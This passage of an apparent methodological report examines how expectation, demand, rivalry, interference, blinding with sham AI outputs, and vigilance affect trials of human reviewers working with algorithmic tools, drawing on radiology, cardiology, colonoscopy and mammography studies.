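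Some professionals are also sceptical of AI advice from the start. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave doctors chest X-rays with diagnostic advice written by human experts, some of it labelled as coming from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when it carried the AI label. A trial among reviewers with that attitude would understate how much the tool could help people who judged its advice on its merits.

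An expectation effect can be a real benefit rather than an error in the trial. If reviewers kept believing in a tool for years and worked better because of it, the agency would gain from that. In the follow-up by Kosch and colleagues, people still rated their performance higher with the imaginary AI after 40 puzzles, but that session lasted about 40 minutes.

### Wanting to give researchers the result they hope for

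A demand effect occurs when participants guess what the researchers want to find and act accordingly. Guessing is easy when the researchers built the tool and each participant works both with and without it, as the Colorado adjudicators did.

I expect demand effects to mainly affect things people can change at will, such as how they rate a tool and how often they accept its suggestions. Suppose a reviewer would normally reject 100 of a tool's suggestions, of which 60 are correct. If the reviewer accepts 20 of them at random out of politeness, about 12 decisions will change from wrong to right and 8 from right to wrong, so the trial will slightly overstate the tool's value. If only 40 of the 100 suggestions were correct, the same politeness would make the tool look worse. The effect on ratings is simpler because a wish to please can only raise them.

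Reviewers may also hope that the tool fails, especially if they think it could replace them. They would then reject good suggestions, which would lower the tool's measured value. In experiment B, reviewers who know that the trial compares them with the algorithm have a reason to look for its mistakes. They might correct more wrong decisions but also overturn more right ones.

There is little direct evidence on this. Von Felten and colleagues interviewed their participants partly to look for demand effects, and nobody suspected a deception even when asked directly. So the cover story worked, but people who believe a cover story can still try to please the researchers.

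The negative descriptions in the experiment by Kloft and colleagues are a better test of whether participants simply played along with what they heard. If they had, those who heard that the AI made people perform worse should have done worse with it "on", but they didn't. The test isn't conclusive, though, because participants may assume that researchers want their AI to succeed whatever the instructions say.

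### Extra effort without the tool

Social scientists call extra effort by a control group the John Henry effect, after the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill. Reviewers who know that colleagues have an algorithm may work harder to show they can manage without one. Suppose reviewers normally get 80 percent of cases right without help and 84 percent with it. If rivalry raises unaided accuracy to 82 percent, the trial will measure a benefit of 2 points instead of 4.

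Reviewers who feel disadvantaged by working without the tool may instead put in less effort, which would inflate the tool's measured value.

Nobody seems to have measured either reaction among people who review algorithmic decisions. The placebo experiments offer a hint, because their participants knew when they were working without the AI. In the first experiment by Kosch and colleagues, everyone read about all three versions before learning which one they would get, and the people without assistance solved as many puzzles as the others. Expectations and rivalry may have had no effect on performance, or expectations may have helped the people with the imaginary AI about as much as rivalry helped the people without it.

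To separate these explanations, researchers would need another group that didn't know anyone had an AI. The default-judgment simulation removed most of the reason for rivalry by keeping its groups apart and unaware of each other's condition. Keeping groups apart and unaware is harder in an agency where reviewers share an office and talk about the new software. Researchers could instead give the control group a sham output, so that everyone seems to have help.

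I expect rivalry to be strongest when reviewers think the trial will decide the future of their jobs. Rivalry probably wouldn't last for years, so it is more likely to make a short trial understate the value of algorithmic help than a long one.

### One reviewer with both kinds of case

Many experiments randomise cases rather than reviewers, so each reviewer has help on some cases and not on others. This cancels out differences in skill between reviewers. But the usual analysis assumes that help on one case does not affect how the reviewer decides another, which statisticians call the no-interference assumption.

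Wang and Baiocchi drop this assumption. They describe a reviewer's assignments as a list of ones and zeros, with a one for each case that came with help. They let each decision depend on the reviewer's whole list, but not on other reviewers' lists. A reviewer with ten cases has 1,024 possible lists, and in principle the decision on any case could depend on which list the reviewer gets. Researchers therefore have to specify which lists they are comparing before they can give a single number for the effect of help.

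Cases can influence each other through learning. *Tool or Tutor?* (He, Li and Puranam, 2025) reports an experiment on lung cancer diagnosis with 336 medical students, some of whom had AI during training, some while making diagnoses and some during both. Training with AI and having it while making diagnoses each independently improved the students' diagnoses. A reviewer who has help on half of the cases may similarly learn from it and do better on the other half, which would shrink the measured value of help. Reviewers could also pick up a tool's mistakes and repeat them when working alone, in which case the trial would underestimate the harm that the tool does.

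Raji and Liu concentrate on a different kind of influence, in which the design of the experiment changes how far people rely on the algorithm. In their model, a judge has a decision in mind for each case. Without a risk score, the judge makes that decision. With one, the judge compares it with the algorithm's recommendation and, if they differ, follows the recommendation with probability J, which Raji and Liu call responsiveness. Earlier work mostly treated J as a fixed trait of each person. Raji and Liu let it depend on the judge's previous cases, in three alternative ways:

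- **Treatment exposure:** J rises with the share of past cases that came with a score. People like to be consistent, so a judge who sees scores only occasionally may largely ignore them.
- **Capacity constraint:** J falls as the algorithm labels more of the judge's cases high-risk, because the judge can act on only so many warnings.
- **Low trust:** J falls as the judge sees the algorithm make more mistakes. This requires the judge to find out what happened in earlier cases, which is often impossible with bail and may be slow with benefits.

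Raji and Liu then compare two trials, each with two identical judges. In one, each judge sees scores in half of their cases. In the other, one judge sees scores in every case and the other never does. The agency mostly wants to know what the judge who always sees scores does, since all judges will work that way if it adopts the algorithm.

Let b be a judge's responsiveness before any exposure and a how strongly exposure changes it. Let ρ be the average difference between the algorithm's recommendation and the judge's own decision, with cash bail counted as 1 and release without it as 0. Under treatment exposure, the expected estimates are:

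Half of each judge's cases with scores: ρ(b + a/2)

One judge with all scores, the other with none: ρ(b + a)

The trial that splits each judge's cases therefore gives an estimate that is too low by aρ/2. Under the capacity constraint, the estimate is too high by aργ/2, where γ is the share of cases that the algorithm labels high-risk. A reviewer with time to follow up ten warnings a week may take all ten seriously during a trial, but will fall behind when the algorithm covers every case and produces twenty. Under the low-trust model, the estimate is also too high, by aρθ/2, where θ is the algorithm's error rate.

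### A threshold that moves with the share of cases

To illustrate treatment exposure, suppose a reviewer makes yes-or-no decisions on benefit claims. In every 1,000 claims that come with a recommendation, the reviewer's own first view differs from the recommendation in 200. The recommendation is right in 140 of these and wrong in 60.

The reviewer's doubt about these 200 recommendations is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the reviewer follows a recommendation if the doubt is below a threshold. The threshold is 30 plus 40 times the share of the reviewer's claims that come with help. For simplicity, suppose the reviewer doubts wrong recommendations no more than right ones.

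| Share of claims with help | Threshold | Recommendations followed, out of 200 | Right ones followed | Wrong ones followed | Net gain in correct decisions per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40 | 80 | 56 | 24 | 32 |
| 50% | 50 | 100 | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| 100% | 70 | 140 | 98 | 42 | 56 |

A trial that gives help on half the claims would show a 4 percentage point improvement in accuracy. The improvement would be 5.6 points once every claim came with help, so the trial would understate the benefit by more than a quarter. If the recommendation were right in only 80 of the 200 disagreements, help would reduce the number of correct decisions by 20 per 1,000 in the trial and by 28 per 1,000 afterwards. Treatment exposure therefore makes a tool's benefit or harm look smaller than it would be with help on every claim.

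Raji and Liu also describe an all-or-nothing version, in which people ignore the algorithm until the share of cases with help passes a threshold, and above that threshold always follow it. If the threshold were 60 percent, a trial that gave help on half the claims would find no effect. With help on every claim, the reviewer in the example would make 80 more correct decisions per 1,000.

### What Raji and Liu's simulations found

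Raji and Liu applied their models to the records of the Dane County bail trial, which cover 1,891 cases that one judge decided over 274 days. They divided the cases among two or three hypothetical judges and simulated how each would have decided. To test treatment exposure, they compared dividing the cases with scores equally among the judges against giving them all to one judge or splitting them 60, 30 and 10 percent among three. How these cases were split changed the estimated effect of the scores on decisions by up to ten times for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. The changes are relative to the effect in the original trial, so a tenfold change may still be small in absolute terms. The estimated effect on whether decisions were correct typically changed about a tenth as much.

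To test the capacity constraint, they varied the risk score at which the algorithm recommended detention. The main text reports that a lower cut-off, which produces more detention recommendations, reduced the estimated effect, as the model predicts. The appendix reports the opposite, so this result is hard to use. To test low trust, they corrected some of the algorithm's wrong recommendations, which raised its accuracy from about 54 percent to 67 percent in the first step. Estimated effects were smaller when the recommendations were less accurate.

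These simulations can't show that real judges behave as the models assume, because Raji and Liu built that behavior into the simulated judges. They also had to treat the real judge's recorded decisions as ones made without algorithmic help, although the judge had seen a score in about half of the cases. They describe the simulations as an illustration rather than a basis for statistical conclusions. I think the formulas are the more useful part of the paper, since an agency can use them to work out which way a trial will err if its reviewers behave in a particular way.

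In an earlier analysis of the trial, Imai and colleagues tested whether a score in one case affected the judge's decisions in others and found no significant effect. Raji and Liu reply that the test couldn't have detected the influence they propose, which in their models depends on the share of cases with scores. The test shuffled the order of the cases but kept that share the same. A better test would give some reviewers help on a quarter of their cases and others on three-quarters, which was impossible with one judge.

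The share of cases that came with a score varied a little from day to day by chance. Raji and Liu found that on days when the share was larger, the judge agreed with the algorithm more often in cases with a score (a correlation of 0.26) and less often in cases without one (−0.18). This fits the treatment exposure model, but the correlations are weak, and Raji and Liu call the evidence "far from conclusive".

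## How far reviewers can be blinded to an algorithm

In a drug trial, the control group can take a pill that looks like the real one. An algorithm's output is harder to imitate, because reviewers read it and act on it. Medical researchers have tried two partial substitutes. With source concealment, every reviewer sees a first assessment but doesn't know whether a person or an algorithm made it. A sham output looks like the algorithm's output but contains no useful advice.

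### Hiding who made the first assessment

A 2023 trial at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center used source concealment on heart ultrasound scans. Doctors use these scans to estimate the ejection fraction, the share of blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat. Normally, a technician called a sonographer traces the edge of the chamber on the video, and software calculates the ejection fraction from the tracing. A cardiologist then checks the tracing and corrects it if necessary.

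The researchers asked 25 sonographers to trace 3,769 scans from the summer of 2019, but 274 had image quality too poor to use. A computer randomly assigned 1,740 of the remaining 3,495 scans to be reviewed with an AI system's tracing and 1,755 with the sonographer's. Ten cardiologists, working at a different time and on separate workstations, then saw each scan with its assigned tracing and could adjust it.

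The AI's tracings had to look like the sonographers'. The AI could trace every frame of every heartbeat, which no sonographer does, so the researchers showed its tracing for only one representative beat. Sonographers measure the heart sometimes from one angle and sometimes from two, so the researchers gave the AI's assessments the same mix. Both kinds of tracing appeared as adjustable outlines in the hospital's usual reporting software.

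The researchers called a change of more than 5 percentage points substantial. Cardiologists made a substantial change to 16.8 percent of the AI's assessments and 27.2 percent of the sonographers', a difference of 10.4 points (95 percent interval 7.7 to 13.2). They spent a median of 54 seconds on each AI assessment and 64 seconds on each sonographer assessment. Doctors consider implanting a defibrillator when the ejection fraction is about 35 percent or lower, and the cardiologists moved 1.3 percent of the AI's assessments and 3.1 percent of the sonographers' across that threshold.

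Reviewers may change an assessment less often because it is better or because they check it less. Concealing the source rules out one reason for checking less, trust in the AI label. To gauge accuracy, the researchers compared the final figures with those cardiologists had reported when the scans were first done. The average gap was 6.29 points in the AI arm and 7.23 in the sonographer arm. This suggests that the AI's assessments led to somewhat better results, but the old reports were fallible too.

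The cardiologists also stayed close to the first assessment they saw. Their final figures differed from it by an average of 2.79 points in the AI arm and 3.77 in the sonographer arm, roughly half as much as they differed from the independent old reports. Reviewers who start from someone else's answer tend to stay near it, even when they don't know who gave it.

An agency whose staff already check each other's first decisions could use the same design to test whether an algorithm could write those decisions instead. It would have to remove many clues, because algorithmic decisions might arrive seconds after the claim, in the same phrasing every time and without typing errors. Putting all decisions into one template and releasing them on the same schedule would help.

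But matching meant that the trial tested a weaker version of the system than a hospital could use. Guidelines recommend measuring the ejection fraction over several heartbeats, which the AI could have done easily. In ordinary work, reviewers will usually know that an algorithm made the assessment. If they distrust algorithms, as the radiologists in the study by Gaube and colleagues did, the agency will gain less than the blinded trial suggests.

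### Checking whether the blinding worked

After each scan, the Cedars-Sinai cardiologists guessed who had made the first assessment. They were right 1,130 times, wrong 845 times and unsure 1,520 times. A blinding index turns such guesses into a score:

Blinding index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all cases = (1,130 − 845) / 3,495 = 0.08

The researchers used Bang's blinding index, which scores each arm separately. A score of 0 means that people guess no better than chance, 1 means that they are always right and −1 means that they are always wrong. The index was 0.088 for the AI arm and 0.075 for the sonographer arm. Separate scores show whether reviewers simply favour one answer, because a cardiologist who knew nothing about the source but always said "AI" would score 1 in the AI arm and −1 in the other.

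By convention, a score between −0.2 and 0.2 counts as good blinding. A score of 0.08 is what we would see if the cardiologists recognised the source in 8 percent of scans and had no idea about the rest. When they guessed, they were right 57 percent of the time, which is too often to be luck if the guesses were independent, so they probably picked up a few clues. Alternatively, cardiologists who expected the AI to be accurate may have guessed "AI" whenever an assessment looked good. The AI arm tended to do better whether the cardiologist guessed AI, guessed sonographer or was unsure, so recognising the source probably didn't produce the result.

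The usual threshold is lenient for a human-review experiment. A reviewer who recognised the algorithm with certainty in one case out of five, and had no idea about the others, would score 0.2 and just pass. The recognisable cases might also be the important ones, because an algorithm sometimes makes a mistake that no colleague would make. The reviewer can then tell both that the decision came from the algorithm and that it may be wrong. In an agency where 4 percent of decisions are wrong, reviewers could recognise every algorithmic error and the overall index would barely change. Researchers should therefore also calculate the index for the algorithm's wrong decisions alone.

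### Giving the control arm a sham output

To conceal whether an assessment came from an algorithm or a person, researchers need a person to produce the competing assessment. They can use a sham output to compare real algorithmic help with help that only looks real.

Shi, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of a Sham-AI Model for Intracranial Aneurysm Detection*, built a sham version of a system that looks for brain aneurysms, weak bulges in the arteries, on CT scans. They wanted the sham's sensitivity, the share of patients with an aneurysm whom it flags, to be near zero so that it would not help anyone find one. They also wanted its specificity, the share of patients without an aneurysm whom it leaves unflagged, to resemble the real system's so that it would raise false alarms about as often.

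The researchers tested both systems on 300 patients, 50 of whom had aneurysms. The real system had a sensitivity of 96 percent and a specificity of 82 percent, while the sham had a sensitivity of 0 percent and a specificity of 76 percent. Twenty-eight radiologists from seven hospitals read the scans of half the patients with the real system and the other half with the sham. After a break long enough to forget the scans, they swapped the systems. The researchers also recorded how the radiologists did without either system.

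The radiologists' sensitivity was 20.7 percentage points higher with the real system than with the sham, and their specificity was the same. With the sham, both measures were 2.6 points lower than when the radiologists worked alone (interval 1.4 to 3.8). The interval excludes zero, so the sham slightly worsened their performance. Shi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that it did not compromise performance, because the loss was within the 5 points they had decided to tolerate.

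The published counts show why sensitivity fell. Twenty-eight radiologists each read the scans of 50 patients with aneurysms, for a total of 1,400 readings. Working alone, they found the aneurysm in 823 readings, or 59 percent. After seeing the sham output, they abandoned 44 correct findings and corrected 7 misses, which left 786, or 56 percent. When the system marks nothing where a radiologist has seen an aneurysm, the radiologist may begin to doubt the finding, so the missing mark acts as bad advice.

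A system's measured effect depends on whether it is compared with a sham or with unaided review. Compared with the sham, the real system raised radiologists' sensitivity by 20.7 points and did not change their specificity. Compared with the radiologists alone, it raised sensitivity by about 18 points and lowered specificity by about 2.6 points. The sham comparison missed the loss in specificity because false alarms misled the radiologists equally in both arms.

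Suppose the reviewers in the earlier example, who check 10,000 decisions of which 400 are wrong, reacted to a tool that flags suspicious decisions as the radiologists did. Compared with a sham, the tool would appear to catch 83 more errors and spoil no correct decisions. Compared with no tool, it would catch about 72 more errors and spoil about 250 more correct decisions. Benefit reviewers may react quite differently from radiologists, but the example shows why a trial with a sham arm should also have an arm with no tool. The agency needs to know what happens if it installs the tool, and the sham comparison shows only what the tool's information adds.

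### The double-blind trial of the aneurysm system

The same team designed a much larger trial with the sham as its control. The protocol, *Assessing the Impact of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Model for Intracranial Aneurysm Detection* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024), calls for 6,450 patients at 25 Chinese hospitals. A workstation randomly assigns each patient's scan to the real system or the sham, and neither the patient nor the radiologists know which. The researchers intend to check the blinding with Bang's index.

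The protocol changes how the output appears, which should prevent most of the harm in the validation study:

1. A junior radiologist reads the scan without any AI and enters the coordinates of each aneurysm on the study website.
2. The workstation compares these coordinates with the system's findings.
3. The website shows only the findings that the radiologist hasn't already marked.
4. The radiologist accepts or rejects each of these, and a senior radiologist reviews the report.

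The radiologist never learns whether the system's output matched the first reading, so the sham's failure to mark a correct finding can't make the radiologist doubt it. The procedure also hides the sham's most obvious weakness, that it misses even large aneurysms.

Radiologists will rarely be able to tell from a single case whether they have the real system or the sham. The researchers expect about 12 in every 100 patients to have an aneurysm, and radiologists with the sham to find about 8 of those. The real system might point out some of the remaining 4, but it and the sham would each raise a false alarm in about 18 of the 88 patients without an aneurysm. Most suggestions would be wrong in both arms, so a radiologist who rejects one learns little about which system made it.

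The trial doesn't appear to have published results yet. BiotechHunter's *IDEAL Study*, a copy of the registry entry, lists it as still recruiting, with the main measurements due to be completed in July 2026 and the whole study in December 2026.

### The ethics and realism of misleading reviewers

A sham gives reviewers false information about real cases. Patients in the aneurysm trial give written consent, and those who refuse get the usual reading without AI. Two radiologists check every scan, and a site must stop if its rate of positive findings falls by more than 5 percent from the previous three months. That rule may not protect patients well. If it means 5 percentage points, a hospital's aneurysm findings could fall by more than half without breaking the rule. If it means 5 percent of the usual rate, a hospital that finds about 60 aneurysms in three months would often break it by chance.

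Misleading caseworkers seems harder to justify. Benefit claimants rarely have an alternative to the agency, and someone who lost their income after a sham recommendation would have good reason to complain. An agency could avoid harming anyone by running the sham on claims it has already settled, but reviewers will know that their answers have no effect and may be less careful than usual, or more careful if they treat the exercise as an exam.

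Telling reviewers beforehand that some outputs are fake, without saying which, respects them more than full deception does, but it also gives them a reason to doubt every output. Reviewers who aren't told may still notice that the tool is often useless, because half of its outputs are fake. In the low-trust model of Raji and Liu, reviewers follow an algorithm less after seeing it make mistakes, so mixing in fake outputs could make the real tool look less useful than it would be in normal use. Giving some reviewers only real outputs and others only fake ones avoids this problem, but it gives each reviewer much longer to work out which version they have.

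### What blinding changes in colonoscopy

Colonoscopy has by far the most evidence on how blinding changes results. A doctor passes a camera through the colon, looks for growths called polyps while withdrawing it, and removes those that could become cancer. The most common type of precancerous polyp is called an adenoma, and the usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one. Computer-aided detection software draws a box around anything on the video that looks like a polyp.

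The doctor searches for adenomas, as an agency reviewer searches for mistakes. However, the detection rate counts only patients with a confirmed adenoma, so it resembles a catch rate and doesn't measure wrong overrides.

Open-label trials at a hospital in Sichuan, China, found large gains. Among 1,058 patients in the first, the detection rate was 29.1 percent with the software and 20.3 percent without it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020) then put the boxes on the doctor's main screen in *The single-monitor trial*. Among 790 patients, the rate was 29.0 percent with the software and 20.9 percent without it, an odds ratio of 1.55 (interval 1.12 to 2.14).

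*Effect of a deep-learning computer-aided detection system on adenoma detection during colonoscopy* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports a sham-controlled trial, CADe-DB, that members of the same group ran at a branch of the hospital in almost the same months. The software's output appeared on a second monitor that only an observer could see, and the observer told the doctor about the alerts. According to the protocol for the aneurysm trial, the observer spoke up only if the doctor had not already found the spot. In the control arm, the second monitor ran a sham system. The adenoma detection rate was 34 percent among the 484 patients with the real system and 28 percent among the 478 with the sham, an odds ratio of 1.36 (interval 1.03 to 1.79).

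Knowledge of the trial arm therefore can't explain the whole benefit in Sichuan. It may explain some of it, since the gain was 8.1 points in the open-label trial by Liu and colleagues and 6.5 points in the blinded one. But the margin of error on that 1.6-point difference is more than 8 points. Two trials would need over 90,000 patients in total to have a good chance of detecting a difference that small, so we can learn very little about the size of the bias by comparing one open-label trial with one blinded trial.

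The two trials differed in ways other than blinding. Hearing about a polyp from an observer may be less effective than seeing a box appear around it. Doctors in the control arms found adenomas in 28 percent of patients in the blinded trial and 21 percent in the open one. Doctors may look harder when an observer sits beside them and the system might be real, or they may have relaxed in the open trial when they knew the software was off. The patients at the two sites may also have differed.

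Doctors in the open-label trial spent 6.7 minutes withdrawing the camera with the software and 6.6 minutes without it, excluding the time for taking samples. This is some evidence against the idea that they searched more carefully when the software was on. They also reported that the software spotted 73 of the 188 adenomas in its arm before they did, though that was their own judgement.

### Stanford's three-month evaluation

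Ladabaum, Shepard and colleagues (2023), in *Computer-aided Detection of Polyps Does Not Improve Colonoscopist Performance*, tested a detection system called GI Genius without the usual features of a trial. Stanford's largest outpatient endoscopy unit had the system on loan from February to May 2022. Doctors got the standard introduction and small signs on the monitors reminding them to consider turning it on, but nobody discussed hypotheses with them. The researchers later took the results from records that Stanford already kept for quality control.

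The doctors used the system in 97 percent of eligible procedures. The analysis covered 619 colonoscopies by 24 doctors during the loan and 619 by the same doctors beforehand. The detection rate was 41.8 percent before the system arrived and 40.1 percent with it. To allow for other changes over the period, the researchers compared this with the change at five Stanford units that didn't have the system. After adjustment for patients' age, sex and reason for the procedure, the odds ratio was 1.14 (interval 0.83 to 1.56). It is above 1 although the raw rate fell, because it also accounts for the change at the other units.

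The Stanford study wasn't blinded, since the doctors could see the boxes, but it removed the pressure to produce a result. Ladabaum and colleagues argue that doctors in the earlier randomised trials knew what the researchers hoped to find, and may therefore have searched the colon more thoroughly or judged polyps more carefully. The Stanford result is a weak test of this argument, because its interval includes a gain as large as the one in the sham-controlled trial.

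They also suggest explanations unrelated to demand effects. Doctors may have ignored polyps that the system didn't mark, wrongly dismissed ones that it did, or searched less carefully because they felt the system would catch everything. Software can only find a polyp that the camera has passed over, and much of the colon's surface lies behind folds. Similarly, a tool that highlights suspicious passages in the documents a caseworker opens can't help with those left unopened.

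Watkins, Ladabaum and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring human–artificial intelligence interactions in a negative pragmatic trial*, surveyed 22 of the 24 doctors after the loan ended. Between 82 and 87 percent said that beforehand they had expected the technology to support their work, had been enthusiastic about AI in endoscopy and had believed it was good for patients. They may have misremembered, since nobody had asked them at the time. Before learning the results, 38 percent thought the system had improved their detection rate, and 62 percent of those who answered a second survey said the results surprised them. As in the placebo experiments, high expectations went with inflated self-assessments but no measurable gain.

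The doctors surveyed did not agree on an explanation. Nearly half said the system had made them concentrate on exposing more of the colon, while 29 percent agreed that it might have led doctors to relax. Doctors with the highest detection rates before the trial were more likely to suspect relaxation. In interviews, some doctors said they enjoyed competing with the system to find polyps first. Such competition would raise a doctor's own performance while the system is on, but the researchers can't say how much it did.

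### Awareness or something else

The table compares five studies of detection software. For the Stanford study, the detection rate without software is from the months before the loan.

| Study | What the doctors knew | Patients | Detection without software | Detection with software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Whether the software was on | 790 | 20.9% | 29.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | Not whether the system was real or sham | 962 | 28% | 34% |
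| Ladabaum and colleagues | Whether the software was on, but not the hypotheses | 1,238 | 41.8% | 40.1% |
| *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* | Whether the software was on | 497 | 37.7% | 38.4% |
| Lux, Saßmannshausen and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* | Whether the software was on | 914 | 32.9% | 34.5% |

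The last two are open-label randomised trials in everyday practice, at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada and at five private practices in Germany. Their doctors were as aware of the software as those in the first Sichuan trials but gained almost nothing from it. Awareness alone doesn't produce a large gain, though it might where doctors are especially motivated to make the technology look good. Lux and colleagues name doctors' motivation to take part as a possible source of bias.

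The broader evidence is mixed. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* pools 48 randomised trials covering 38,986 patients. It estimates that GI Genius, the system Stanford borrowed, raises the detection rate by a factor of 1.15 (interval 1.08 to 1.22). *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy in real-world clinical practice* (Wei, Fay and colleagues, 2023) found a factor of 0.96 (interval 0.85 to 1.07) across four non-randomised studies of the same system. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large, but the non-randomised studies may have compared different kinds of patients.

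Across all 12 non-randomised studies of several systems in the review by Wei and colleagues, detection was higher with software by a factor of 1.13 (interval 1.01 to 1.28). The pooled rates were much closer, at 36.3 percent with software and 35.8 percent without, because the factor averages each study's own comparison. MDedge's *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Falls Short in Real-World Practice* describes a similar review by Patel and colleagues of eight non-randomised studies with 9,782 patients. Detection was 44 percent with software and 38 percent without, a factor of 1.11 (interval 0.97 to 1.28). Patel and colleagues think that doctors feel less psychological pressure to show a benefit in ordinary practice. But their estimate is only slightly below the one for GI Genius in randomised trials, and its interval is too wide to show that the benefit disappears.

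Other randomised trials have found little or no benefit. HealthDay's *AI Does Not Improve Advanced Colorectal Neoplasia Detection Rate* reports a Spanish trial of 3,213 people whose stool tests had shown signs of blood. Doctors found advanced growths in 34.8 percent of people with the software and 34.6 percent without it. The Hospitalist reports no significant difference in a trial of another system, EndoVigilant. In *Clinical Evaluation of PolyDeep, A Computer-Aided Detection System*, 240 patients each had two colonoscopies in a row so that researchers could count the adenomas missed in the first. Doctors missed 21.3 percent of adenomas with the software and 18.1 percent without it, a difference that was not significant.

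Differences in starting skill and patients explain some of the variation. Lux and colleagues note that earlier trials found larger benefits where detection rates were initially low, as in Sichuan. In their own trial, doctors who had found adenomas in fewer than a quarter of their patients without the software gained 5.9 points and the others gained 0.9, but neither gain was significant. *A retrospective cohort study evaluating the impact of computer-aided detection* describes three doctors at a rural American centre, none of them a specialist in digestive diseases, whose detection rate rose from 30.1 to 35.8 percent after they began using the software. The Stanford results fit this pattern less well, because even the doctors there with low starting rates didn't improve.

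False alarms may also matter more in daily work than in a trial. Rex's *Another real world U.S. trial of computer aided detection fails to impress* summarises an evaluation in which 82 percent of doctors were concerned about too many false positives and 58 percent found the software distracting. The gastroenterologist Aasma Shaukat told MDedge that researchers often don't know what the doctors in these studies believed about the tool, so it's hard to test whether belief affected the results.

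Observation may even hide a benefit of the software. Lux and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors who knew that someone was timing their withdrawal of the camera took longer and found adenomas in more patients. Their trial recorded every examination in both arms on video. They had expected a detection rate of 25 percent without the software but got 32.9 percent. Their doctors were very experienced and many patients were returning after earlier polyps, so recording may not have contributed. If being recorded did help, it left fewer missed adenomas for the software to find.

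Awareness of the arm probably contributed to the early open-label results, but nobody has shown that it contributed much. The sham-controlled trial is the most direct evidence, and it found a benefit at one Chinese hospital. The weaker results elsewhere could come from more skilled doctors, different patients, different software or less careful searching. An agency should therefore not assume that a tool's benefit in an open-label trial is mostly illusory, or expect a blinded trial alone to predict how the tool will perform in another office. Doctors who use the software for months may also perform differently without it, which later sections discuss.

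### What neither method can hide

In all the blinded trials, the reviewers still had good reason to think they were being studied. The Cedars-Sinai cardiologists had signed consent forms and had to guess the source of every assessment. The radiologists in the aneurysm trial enter their findings on a study website. The doctors in the sham-controlled colonoscopy trial worked beside an observer. Blinding makes any extra care more likely to cancel out between the arms, but it can't show how accurate the reviewers will be on an ordinary day.

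Reviewers also know that they are reviewing. A cardiologist who sees a tracing knows that someone or something has already assessed the scan, and that the job is to accept or correct it. The cardiologists tended to stay close to the first figure because of this arrangement, whoever had drawn the tracing. Similarly, a caseworker who receives a finished decision with a button to approve it will not investigate the claim as if nobody had looked at it before, even without knowing that an algorithm made the decision.

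Neither method can blind the comparison between human review and automation alone, because the automated arm has no reviewer to mislead. Researchers can instead hide the whole experiment, as Zalando did in its pilot. In an agency, this would mean discarding some of the reviewers' corrections to decisions about real people, including some that were right.

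## Attention when errors are rare

Even a perfectly blinded trial can differ from ordinary work in how long reviewers work at a stretch and how often they see an error, and both can change the share of errors they catch. The default-judgment and Colorado experiments gave people ten or twelve cases at a time, while a caseworker may approve decisions all day. Researchers also have reason to add errors to a test, because ordinary decisions contain so few.

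### Time on the task

In 1943, the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to study why British airmen watching radar screens missed German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. He published his best-known experiment, the clock test, in 1948. As Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) recount in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, air force observers watched a clock hand for two hours and had to report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour, and Mackworth recommended limiting such shifts to 30 minutes.

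Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the research, presents results from three laboratories that found it when about 30 signals appeared an hour. The findings have influenced working rules, such as the breaks that European airport baggage screeners must take every 20 to 30 minutes.

Mackworth's observers did all the watching themselves. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied people supervising automation, which is closer to reviewing algorithmic decisions. Participants in a simulated flight steered and managed fuel while an automated routine watched for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants and kept changing for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were much worse than the others at catching its failures, which the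 researchers called complacency. When people only had to monitor, they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was.

A trial that gives reviewers protected time may find a higher catch rate than the agency will get once reviewers also have to answer phones and emails. Experience may not help much. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review, reports complacency among both novices and experts and concludes that simple practice doesn't overcome it.

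The largest study of the vigilance decrement in real work did not find one. In England, two readers examine each woman's breast X-rays (mammograms) for cancer, usually in batches of about 35 women. If attention faded during a batch, two readers working in the same order would both be least attentive on the same women. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial of 1,194,147 women and 360 readers that randomised whether the second reader worked through the batch in the same order as the first or in the opposite order. Cancer detection was 0.88 percent with opposite orders and 0.87 percent with the same order, which was not a significant difference. At most centres the second reader could look up the first reader's decision, which might have hidden an effect, but the result was the same at the 16 centres whose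 systems prevented this.

In their 2024 analysis of the same trial, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues counted cancers that appeared within three years of screening to estimate how many the readers had missed. Detection did not fall significantly as readers worked through 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. The share of women a reader wanted to recall for further tests fell from 4.66 to 3.24 percent, mostly because readers raised fewer false alarms, and the average reading time fell from 74 to 55 seconds.

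These results don't rule out some loss of attention. The confidence interval is narrow for each additional five cases, but over 200 cases it includes a drop of about a fifth in the odds of finding a cancer. A Norwegian study of 610,104 women found that detected cancers fell by 5 percent over the first 100 cases, while false alarms fell by 19 percent.

Mammogram readers differ from radar operators in ways that probably help them stay attentive. A mammogram stays on the screen until the reader moves on, whereas the double jump in Mackworth's clock test lasted only a moment. Readers also choose their own breaks. Most benefit reviewers can also keep a case open until they are ready to move on, and some choose their own breaks, so the clock test is a poor guide to how their work changes over a day.

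If reviewers behave like the English readers, a trial with short sessions will overstate the rate of wrong overrides. Suppose that rate falls from 1 percent early in a session to 0.7 percent later, in proportion to the fall in recalls, while the catch rate stays at 50 percent. In the agency with 10,000 decisions and 400 errors, review would prevent a net 104 errors a year at the early rate and 133 at the later one.

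### Missing what seldom appears

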